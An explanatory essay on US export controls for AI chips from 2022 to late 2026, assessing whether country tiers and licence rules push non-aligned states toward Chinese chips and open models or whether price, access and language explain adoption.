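# Do American limits on AI chip exports push non-aligned states toward Chinese AI?

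## How American rules sort countries for AI chip exports

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. The restrictions first covered China, and from 2023 they covered other countries as well. Two administrations have since changed which countries sellers need permission to export these chips to. Tiered chip access means any export rules that base a country's access on how much the US government trusts it.

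Critics argue that the rules drive countries outside the trusted group to Chinese chips, cloud services and models. Others respond that these countries adopt Chinese AI because it is cheap and easy to get, or that they stay with American chips because nothing else is good enough. The dispute is mostly about non-aligned states, meaning countries that decline to side with either the United States or China and deal with both. Settling it requires a clear record of which countries faced restrictions and when. US officials have changed how they group countries three times since 2022, and one of those groupings never took effect in practice.

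### Chips, the AI stack and export licences

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to train or run large AI models. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed for games and 3D graphics and handle many calculations at once, as the law firm King & Wood Mallesons explains in its guide to the 2025 rules. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative.

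Chips are the bottom layer of the AI stack, followed by the data centres and cloud services that house them and rent them out, then the models, and then the applications people use. A country can buy each layer from a different supplier. A ministry in Brasília could run a Chinese model on American chips in a Brazilian-owned data centre, so "turning to Chinese AI" can mean changing suppliers at only one layer. American export rules apply mainly to chips and, since November 2026, to some chip rentals. They do not stop anyone from using an open model, whose weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves) anyone may download and run.

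An export licence is the government's permission for a particular sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and handles the applications. The rules cover shipments out of the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties inside a foreign country. They also cover many chips made abroad, because the foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to foreign goods that depend on American technology or tools. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore need an American licence to be shipped to Jakarta.

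A seller can export chips that require a licence if officials approve the application, and the chance of approval depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Case-by-case review starts with neither presumption. BIS also writes licence exceptions, which let a seller ship without applying if the buyer and the order meet certain conditions. Even an application that is likely to succeed takes time and paperwork, and a developer who has promised customers chips by a certain date may mind the delay as much as the risk of refusal.

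BIS uses total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips need a licence. TPP is a measure of computing power that rises with the speed of a chip's processing units and with how much work they do in parallel. The strictest category, control number 3A090.a, covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance per unit of area is high enough.

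### The 2023 licence groups

The October 2022 controls required a licence for advanced chips going to China and to certain companies on BIS's Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. BIS argued that such chips would help the Chinese military design weapons, process intelligence and run surveillance.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to more countries. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence for every destination in the bureau's country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless the country also belonged to one of two more trusted groups, A:5 and A:6. The bureau had drawn up these groups for older purposes. D:1 lists countries of national-security concern, D:4 lists countries of missile-technology concern, and D:5 lists countries under an American arms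 embargo. D:5 has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The chip rules treat Macau like a D:5 country.

Officials applied a presumption of denial to license applications for Macau and D:5 countries, and a presumption of approval to those for other destinations. An application to export chips to a buyer in a D:1 or D:4 country would therefore normally succeed.

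BIS also required a licence for exports to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company operated. A Malaysian company could therefore buy H100s without a licence, but the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company could not. The rule was meant to stop diversion, the unauthorised transfer of controlled chips to a barred buyer or country.

The public comments BIS recorded on the 2022 rule already included a warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by excluded American goods. A member of Congress had passed it on from a constituent. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and meant to keep its controls as focused as possible.

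### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the licence requirement for the most powerful AI chips to every country, then eased it to different degrees for different countries. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the aim as keeping the technology from countries of concern while making sure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The administration wanted foreign countries as customers, but on terms it could supervise.

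Eighteen allies made up the top tier. Twelve were European: Britain, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based in any of the eighteen could generally keep buying chips without a licence once they certified that they would follow certain rules on resale and renting. BIS chose these places because their governments had taken measures against diversion and their firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served interests shared with the United States.

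Macau and the arms-embargoed states of group D:5 were at the other end, and nothing changed for them. All other countries, including India, Malaysia and Singapore, fell into the middle tier, which held most of the world's countries.

BIS wrote the middle tier's limits in TPP, but they are easier to picture as numbers of H100 chips. The rule's exemption for small orders was 26.9 million TPP, which the law firm Steptoe (2025) gives as 1,700 H100s. One H100 therefore comes to about 26,900,000 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 15,800 TPP, more than three times the level at which the strictest category begins. The cap for a whole country was 790 million TPP, and 790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 gives 50,000 H100s, which is also Steptoe's figure. Because the limits are set in TPP, a newer chip with twice the TPP would use up the same allowance with half as many units.

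A buyer in the middle tier had several ways to get chips:

- **Small orders.** A single buyer could import up to 1,700 H100s a year with a notice to BIS and no licence, provided it bought directly from the exporter and not through a distributor. Steptoe notes that these chips did not count towards the country cap.
- **Ordinary licences.** These drew on the country cap of 50,000 H100s, which covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027. BIS counted chips installed, so a chip that broke or left the country freed up room.
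- **A deal between governments.** If a government gave Washington suitable assurances about protecting the chips, BIS could raise its cap by up to 100%, to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s.
- **Approved data-centre operators.** BIS called them validated end users. An operator that passed a security review and gained "national" status had a separate limit for each country where it held that status. The limit was about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025, rising to 270,000 a year later and 320,000 in 2027. None of this counted against the country cap.

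Operators from top-tier countries could also apply for "universal" status, which let them build almost anywhere with a single approval. Those with this status had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside the tier. American operators also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

A middle-tier country could therefore host many more chips than the 50,000 figure that dominated the public argument. One approved operator could have installed six times that number by 2027, and a country could have several such operators. But a country could reach large scale only through companies that the US government had vetted and whose approval it could withdraw. BIS also meant to keep the middle tier behind, so it set the national operators' allowances about 12 months, or one generation, short of the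 clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

The rule also introduced a licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS exempted open models and placed no new limits on using any model over the internet.

Steptoe reports that most critics objected to the middle tier, arguing that it was too complicated and would push undecided countries towards partners such as China. Some of the loudest complaints came from allies left out of the top tier, including Poland and Israel.

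### Abandonment and the gap that followed

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. According to the risk-intelligence firm Kharon, the stated reasons were that the rule would have stifled American innovation and had damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The second reason is close to the critics' argument, and it came from the agency that had written the rule four months earlier. However, diplomatic offence is not evidence that any country bought Chinese chips as a result. BIS issued new guidance at the same time, including a warning about using Huawei's Ascend chips.

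The country caps never took effect, but exporters faced 18 months of legal uncertainty. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved parts of the 2023 requirements into a different section of the regulations, so when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the rule, exporters could not be sure whether the earlier requirements still applied. BIS received questions about the November 2023 requirement, according to Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, resolved part of the question by confirming that firms with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau still needed a licence, even for operations elsewhere.

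Meanwhile, the administration preferred deals with individual governments. Steptoe expected large chip sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, two firms that the abandoned rule would have barred from placing orders that large. Policy towards China also softened slightly in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip licences for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

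### The November 2026 rule

The present rules date from 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The text uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the rule, according to the bureau's press statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

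The important change for the exclusion debate is a new licence requirement for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as its reason. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatens import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower standing in the export-control system for governments that tolerate evasion.

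Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the exemption depends on monthly reports, and the law firm Morrison Foerster specifies in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the party shipping the chips must file them. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian-owned data centre needs one for the same chips. The rule restricts locally owned data centres most. Countries willing to rent from American firms lose little, but a government that wants sovereign AI, meaning computing, data or models under its own control, now depends on decisions in Washington.

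A separate rule covers remote access, which means renting computing power on chips in another country without owning or importing them. Before this rule, such renting was largely outside US export controls. BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Many Chinese companies that could not buy H100s rented them abroad. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, describes Chinese technology firms turning to data centres in Southeast Asia to train their next models.

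Under the new control, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. The abandoned country cap was about 66 times as large, but it applied to the chips in a country rather than only to the computing power provided to those companies.

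BIS counts linked data centres together if they share resources and balance workloads, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting work across sites. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence once it rents a large share of them to a Chinese firm. BIS reviews licence applications case by case. The control does not cover systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media companies.

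The rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule and, as Morrison Foerster explains, restores the earlier licence requirements for destinations in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The 2023 country classification therefore applies again, with five countries added to it.

BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027 and may amend the rule in response. Data centres that already provided computing above the threshold to Chinese or other D:5 customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the claims in the rule about the legality of those earlier arrangements could be challenged.

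### Who was restricted, and when

The table sets out the position of ordinary local buyers, leaving aside subsidiaries of American and Chinese companies.

| Country | From November 2023 | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | No licence needed | Middle tier | No licence needed |
| Malaysia | No licence needed | Middle tier | Licence needed |
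| Brazil | No licence needed | Middle tier | Licence needed |
| Thailand | No licence needed | Middle tier | Licence needed |
| Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa | Depends on country group | Middle tier, unless in group D:5 | Depends on country group |

None of the five African states is among the 18 allies of 2025 or the five countries of 2026. American licence rules apply to each of them only if BIS places it in group D:1, D:4 or D:5, which an exporter has to look up in the country table in Supplement No. 1 to Part 740 of the bureau's regulations. Countries in none of those groups have never needed a licence in practice, because BIS did not enforce the one rule that would have covered them.

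Malaysia and Brazil came under an enforceable licence requirement only on 19 November 2026. When their governments and companies bought from China before that date, they were not responding to a requirement in force against them, though they may have been responding to the prospect of one. For four months in 2025, companies across the middle tier had to plan for caps they expected to take effect, and after May 2025 they knew a replacement was coming but not what it would contain. For most of the period since 2023, an explanation based on American restrictions therefore has to rely on such expectations.

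The lists also don't follow political alignment. The 2026 list includes Thailand, a US treaty ally, but not India, which has no alliance with the United States and buys Russian arms. The 2025 middle tier included Poland, a NATO member, alongside India and Malaysia. In 2026, BIS says it judges countries by the risk that chips will be diverted, which depends more on a country's data-centre trade and customs enforcement than on its foreign policy.

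## The view that exclusion pushes countries toward China

The exclusion view is the claim that American restrictions cause countries to turn to Chinese AI. Its fullest statements date from early 2025, when about 150 middle-tier countries expected caps on the chips they could import. Some proponents thought those countries would buy from China, while others thought they would try to build something that neither the United States nor China controlled.

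### The think-tank case

In *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (Brookings Institution, 2025), John Villasenor noted that operators with universal status could place at most 25% of their computing power outside the top tier, and at most 7% in any one country there. He reasoned that each operator would pick its three best markets, using up 21 of the 25 percentage points and leaving very little for most other countries. India and Brazil might be among the chosen markets and still get less computing power than their companies needed.

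Villasenor expected the countries left short of chips to seek a supply chain free of American technology, which would put them beyond the reach of the foreign direct product rule. He thought Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates had the resources to try. He called the restrictions "a surefire way to push them into building non-U.S. alliances", including closer technology ties with China. American chip design would suffer in turn, because foreign sales help pay for the next generation of chips.

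Villasenor wrote ten days after the rule came out. He argued from incentives and named no buyer who had switched. His calculation also covers only one route to American chips. Local companies could instead apply for national status or draw on the country cap, though he doubted that either would meet demand.

Barath Harithas gave a longer and more cautious version of this argument in *The AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. He judged Huawei one to two generations behind Nvidia and did not expect it to fill the gap soon. He expected middle-tier countries to accept the rules in public and use up their allowance of American chips first. Later, some might pool their money for a "Third Way", a set of chips and software well short of the best but good enough for most commercial work. He suggested chips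 designed for narrow industrial jobs or based on RISC-V, an architecture that anyone may build on, though he admitted that most RISC-V work on AI was at an early stage.

In this argument, the limits push countries toward China mainly through open models. The 2025 rule exempted open models, which gave developers a reason to publish their weights, and countries short of chips would want models that need little computing power. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek already offered free models of that kind, so a country could come to depend on Chinese AI without any agreement with Beijing. This is more plausible than a sudden switch to Huawei chips, but harder to attribute to American policy, since a company with all the chips it wants may still download DeepSeek's model because it is free.

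Harithas proposed adding an intermediate tier with higher caps rather than scrapping the rule. He thought the existing system could last as long as compliance cost less than switching, rival technology stayed inefficient and China's own progress was slower than Washington feared. He also thought the Trump administration would probably keep and expand the rule, but that forecast failed within months. CSIS states that no sponsor paid directly for the report. Brookings describes its funders as diverse and attributes the views in its commentary to the author alone.

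### Nvidia and the Trump administration

Nvidia sells the restricted chips, so it profits from looser rules whether or not the exclusion view is correct. In January 2025 it had over 80% of the GPU market, according to Fortune (2025). A second Fortune article (2025) reported that Nvidia earned more from chips sold abroad than at home, and that 17% of its revenue came from China.

In Nvidia's first attack on the 2025 rule, *Statement on the Biden Administration's Misguided 'AI Diffusion' Rule* (2025), its head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness and restrict technology already found in gaming PCs. He did not mention buyers turning to China. An Nvidia source quoted in Combs's *US chip export 'AI diffusion' rules are under the microscope* (2025) added that the rule would cover chips used for health care and scientific research. However,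 Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, warned in TechTarget's *Biden's AI diffusion rule met with heavy backlash* (2025) that forcing countries to choose sides could alienate partners and strengthen China's position.

That spring, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress that companies turn to competitors like Huawei where American platforms are absent, according to GuruFocus' *Nvidia Faces $5.5 Billion Hit as Huang Flags Huawei AI Challenge* (2025). However, he was objecting to limits on Nvidia's sales to China, which is a different case from a Malaysian or Brazilian company waiting for a licence.

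Later that month the Trump administration dropped the rule, partly because it had offended dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. The administration also had a political reason to criticize its predecessor's work. Fear of Huawei seems to have influenced the later decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a press report that White House officials had found a large Huawei system as capable as a comparable Nvidia one.

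Yet in November 2026 the same administration imposed licence requirements on five countries that had previously been exempt. According to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026), BIS said it was still "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology". Officials who had objected to ranking countries evidently came to see diversion as the bigger problem.

### From a licence to a Chinese contract

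The exclusion view depends on a chain of events, in which a licence or cap must first make the supply of American chips uncertain. There is good evidence that this happens. A week after the November 2026 rule took effect, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report carried in The Straits Times, *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The rule required licences, but Dell and Supermicro told buyers that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

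A cap creates a shortage gradually, because the permitted computing power stays fixed while everyone else's grows. Harithas calculated that the 2025 allowance of 50,000 H100s would have covered about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 13,200 of the GB300s that followed. Delays also harm developers, who borrow heavily to build data centres and need paying tenants soon after opening.

Buyers then hedge by looking for a second source in case the first one fails, and that source may well be another American company. Harithas expected owners with empty racks to lease them to American cloud firms that already had permission to install chips. The November 2026 rule's exemption for American companies creates a similar incentive. A government could also stockpile chips or share a data centre with its neighbours. Uncertainty about American supply can therefore make a country more dependent on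 American firms, and Harithas thought this was part of the 2025 rule's purpose.

A Chinese supplier then has to win a first contract. To sell chips, it needs enough of them to export, and Harithas thought China would keep most of its limited output at home. Models are an easier way to enter the market, because once a developer publishes one, any number of customers can use it.

The last link in the argument is the difficulty of switching back. A customer that has moved its data, trained its staff and rebuilt its applications around one supplier's systems will be reluctant to change again. Harithas described this reluctance, but to explain why countries would stay with American suppliers. Developers already write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and he thought moving from it to Huawei would in time become prohibitively expensive. Huawei would have to overcome that lock-in before it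 could benefit from any of its own. The difficulty also depends on the layer of the AI stack. An owner who fills a data centre with Huawei's Ascend chips is committed for years, whereas a company running a Chinese open model on Nvidia chips can replace the model fairly easily.

China provides the best evidence that customers lost to export controls do not return. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports Huang's claim that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. By the time President Trump agreed to H200 sales, Beijing was encouraging companies to use domestic chips. H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). But China had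 its own chipmakers to protect and a government determined to buy from them, while Brazil and Malaysia have no company like Huawei.

### Too few chips, or second-class status

The exclusion view combines two motives that would produce different evidence. The first is practical. A company that cannot get enough American chips buys what it can. If this is why buyers turn to China, delayed projects and slow or refused licences should come before orders for Ascend chips or contracts with Chinese cloud companies. The orders should come mostly from places with large data-centre plans. Harithas expected Malaysia to suffer most from the 2025 rule, followed by India. New orders should also fall once licences are granted.

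The other motive is resentment at being ranked below allies. Harithas thought even countries with little chance of leading in AI would resent hearing that "you are not allowed to try". A resentful government might favour Chinese suppliers even if it had no use for 50,000 H100s, and might continue to do so after Washington lifted the restriction. Evidence of this would appear in official statements and public contracts. Resentment could have influenced governments from January 2025, when the ranking became public, even though the caps never took effect.

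Early reactions to the November 2026 rule show concern about status but little sign of a turn to China. Singapore's government called the country "a trusted international business hub" and was discussing the rule's details with American officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Experts interviewed for CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* (2026) also saw a risk to the region's reputation. Singapore was trying to recover its standing with Washington. But this was its position within a day of the announcement, and governments take much longer to change suppliers.

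### The satellite precedent

Opponents of export controls often cite American restrictions on satellites. In 1998 Congress voted to treat commercial communications satellites as munitions, after an outcry over whether two American firms, Loral and Hughes, had helped China improve its rockets. From March 1999 the State Department licensed satellite exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Foreign satellites containing even one controlled American part also needed permission, which in practice ruled out launching them from China. The French manufacturer Alcatel responded by designing satellites without such parts and marketing them as "ITAR-free". Chinese rockets were launching these satellites by 2005.

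By industry estimates, American companies' share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from roughly two-thirds in the late 1990s to between a third and a half for most of the following decade. The export controls were only one cause. Demand fell when the telecoms boom ended, and European manufacturers were becoming stronger anyway. Thales Alenia Space's ITAR-free line included fewer than ten satellites, and some turned out to contain controlled American parts. The company blamed its suppliers and discontinued the line. In 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's lighter controls.

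The satellite episode supports Villasenor's point that a foreign manufacturer will redesign a complex product to escape American jurisdiction. It offers much less support for the claim that buyers go to China, since the main beneficiaries were European companies that already knew how to build satellites and had to replace only certain components. A country that wants to avoid American AI chips has to replace the processor, the software written for it and a manufacturing process that relies on American tools. No European company offers a comparable chip in large numbers. Switching is therefore harder than it was for satellite buyers, but a buyer who does switch has few alternatives to Chinese suppliers.

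Harithas preferred a comparison with the American sanctions on Huawei and ZTE, which he credits with starting China's drive for self-sufficiency in 2019. He acknowledged that Washington had cut China off, while middle-tier countries would still get an allowance of chips. But he argued that governments consider everything they depend on the United States for, and that they would become warier of relying on it for chips if they saw it pressure close allies such as Canada.

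### Statements since the November 2026 rule

Since November 2026, critics have repeated parts of the argument, mostly as it applies to China itself. Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, contends in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* (2026) that cutting Chinese companies off from the best chips helps Beijing achieve the self-sufficiency it wants. He also argues that controls on computing power cannot work without spreading to more and more of the digital economy. The November rule, which extends to chip rentals, fits that description. Mueller predicts a stronger Chinese industry but says little about who will buy its products abroad.

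Huang, again defending sales to China, told House investigators on 1 December that the United States must not repeat "the same mistake we made with 5G" and let China lead in AI infrastructure, according to EconoTimes. Two days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. He did not criticise the new licences or claim that the five countries would turn to Huawei. These omissions may mean little, because the senators were questioning him about possible smuggling by an Nvidia customer, and he had good reason to stress compliance.

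Commentators in Southeast Asia are closer to the original claim. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes how the region attracted both American and Chinese investment partly by staying neutral. *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* (Okun and Viterale, 2026) argues that companies in Singapore and Malaysia now find it harder to belong to both technology systems, but does not predict that they will choose the Chinese one. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero counts Chinese AI companies among the losers, because they had been the main renters of computing power in the region's data centres.

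## The view that price and easy access explain Chinese adoption

The price-and-access view is that countries adopt Chinese AI because it is cheap, open and available, and would do so under any American chip rules. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* is a useful statement of this view because Microsoft competes with Chinese firms to sell AI services. It attributes DeepSeek's spread in poorly served markets to a free chatbot and a licence that lets anyone reuse the model, with help in Africa from partners such as Huawei. It does not cite chip rules as a cause.

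*Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more American companies are warming to Chinese open models as the gap in quality closes. Export limits cannot explain this interest, because they don't restrict these companies' supply of chips. At least some of the demand in other countries probably has the same ordinary causes, though the limits could still add to it in the countries that face them.

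### From published weights to a working service

The developer of an open model publishes its weights under a licence. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download, modify and run the model, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. Some Chinese licences are less simple. Alibaba attached its own terms to the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes, so a company has to read them before building a product.

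A local company then downloads the files. The two V4 models that DeepSeek released in April 2026 are 160 and 865 gigabytes, according to the software developer Willison. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs at least three of these chips, because running it takes some memory beyond what the files fill, and the larger one needs at least eleven. Many small firms start with a smaller model.

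Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, adapted two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3, the larger with 32 billion parameters, to Uganda's 40 or so languages (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025, *Sunflower*). Most of these languages have little text online, so its developers scanned out-of-print books and transcribed over 500 hours of talk radio. They trained the models further on this material, taught them to follow instructions, and then used pairs of better and worse answers to reduce invented facts and endless repetition. The further training on books and radio took about eight hours for the larger model, on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Even the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a Ugandan buyer import that many without a licence.

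A company can run a Chinese model on its own chips, rent chips, or pay a hosting firm for each request. Doubleword, one such firm, charges what DeepSeek itself charged for the same model at peak hours, according to the price list in Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*. A customer can therefore use a Chinese model without buying a Chinese chip or paying a Chinese company. But chip rules and the choice of model are only partly separate, because the model still has to run on somebody's chips.

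American developers also publish open models, including Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and a local firm could follow the same steps with any of them. Openness alone therefore doesn't explain why developers pick Chinese models. Ernest Mwebaze of Sunbird tested both Chinese and American models and found that Qwen handled Ugandan languages better, cost less and was easier to customise, according to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026). Sunbird's published scores are more mixed. Before any adaptation, Qwen 3 beat Gemma 3 on one standard measure of translation and lost to it on another. Both scored poorly, and most of the improvement came from Sunbird's own training.

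### What the models cost

Developers charge for hosted models by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and charge more for the tokens the model writes than for those the customer sends. A small company in Kampala might use a hosted model to answer 20,000 customer questions a month. If each request contains 2,000 tokens of instructions, background documents and the question, and each answer is 500 tokens long, the company uses 40 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens a month. With Claude Fable 5.2, a million input tokens cost $8 and a million output tokens cost $40, so the monthly bill is 40 × 8 + 10 × 40 = $720.

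The American prices below come from OpenAI's autumn 2026 price list, which predates GPT-6.2; Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Claude Sonnet 5*; and Puter's developer guide, *Gemini API Pricing* (2026). The V4-Flash price is the peak rate in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* as of early September.

| Model | Developer | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
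| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $10.00 | $50.00 | $900 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8.00 | $40.00 | $720 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (from 1 December) | Google | $4.00 | $20.00 | $360 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | $2.00 | $10.00 | $180 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $10.00 | $180 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | $2.00 | $6.00 | $140 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, hosted by Doubleword | DeepSeek | $1.32 | $3.96 | $92 |
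| DeepSeek V4-Flash | DeepSeek | $0.44 | $1.32 | $31 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 | $9 |

Fable costs the Kampala company about 23 times as much as V4-Flash. DeepSeek halves its rates outside peak hours, but one of the weekday peaks runs from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. Kampala time, when a support desk is busy.

The cheapest model in the table, GPT-6 Luna, is American. It costs less than a third of V4-Flash's peak rate and less than its off-peak rate. The two models differ in quality, so the company would have to test whether either answers its customers well enough. Chinese AI is cheaper mainly in comparison with the best American models, which a support desk may not need.

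The price gap between the top models has also narrowed. In early August 2026, Anthropic charged $50 for a million output tokens from Fable 5, about 57 times the $0.87 that DeepSeek charged for V4-Pro. DeepSeek then raised its peak price to $3.96 (Rai 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*), and Anthropic later cut its price to $40 with Fable 5.2, so Anthropic now charges about 10 times as much.

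African developers told the New York Times that using a Chinese open model is like owning a house and using a closed American one is like renting, according to 国际在线's *非洲的开发者们更愿意使用中国AI模型* (2026), a summary by a Chinese state broadcaster. But running an open model also costs money. If the Kampala company rented one suitable chip around the clock at an assumed $2 an hour, it would pay about $1,460 a month, more than any bill in the table. Running its own model makes sense if the company has far more requests, can rent the chip for only part of the day, or needs to keep its data private.

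The most striking reported saving comes from JibuDocs, a Kenyan tool that makes paper legal records searchable. Its co-founder, Sentai Simons, told Xinhua that he spent about $25,000 adapting a Chinese model with a million legal files and maintaining the tool, and that Claude would have cost over $1 million. The estimate is his own and depends heavily on what he counted. If each file held 10,000 tokens and the model wrote a 1,000-token summary of it, one pass through the files would cost $120,000 with Fable 5.2 and $30,000 with Sonnet 5. Simons may have included repeated passes or years of user searches, but a cheaper American model would have closed much of the gap.

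Some firms use both Chinese and Western models. Curacel, a Nigerian company that processes insurance claims, found models from the Chinese developer Zhipu comparable to Western ones and cheaper for high-volume work such as extracting data. Human Progress' *China's AI is surging across Africa* quotes a New York Times report that "thousands of developers across Africa" had turned to Chinese models in the past year. Most of the detailed accounts come from that report or from Chinese state media, and nearly all of them feature Simons and Mwebaze.

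### Barriers other than price

A company with $180 to spend may still be unable to pay for an American model, because American developers usually bill in dollars to an international bank card, which many small firms in poor countries lack. DeepSeek's paid service has a similar drawback, since customers have to top up a balance first. A free chatbot or a downloaded model avoids the payment problem, but a firm that downloads a model must find chips to run it.

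Some countries cannot buy the American services. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China or Hong Kong (Gordon 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Microsoft's researchers suggested that restrictions on American services help explain DeepSeek's popularity in countries such as Belarus, Cuba and Russia (Desmarais, *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*). These restrictions come from sanctions and company policy rather than limits on chip exports, and those countries are hardly non-aligned. Desmarais adds that DeepSeek is the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers, so some people use it without choosing it.

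Language matters more in Uganda or Nigeria. Africa has over 2,000 living languages, and ChatGPT officially supported 59 languages worldwide when Akera and colleagues wrote in October 2025. When they asked it in Acholi how to apply for a passport, it misinterpreted the question as one about distances. But DeepSeek's hosted model was worse than the American models at translating 31 Ugandan languages into English. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.308, against 0.354 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.408 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The larger Sunflower model scored 0.435, though GPT-4o easily beat it on general-knowledge questions in three African languages. All of these models are now old, and The Star's *Africa emerges as new arena in US-China competition over artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how Google has been expanding its African language data.

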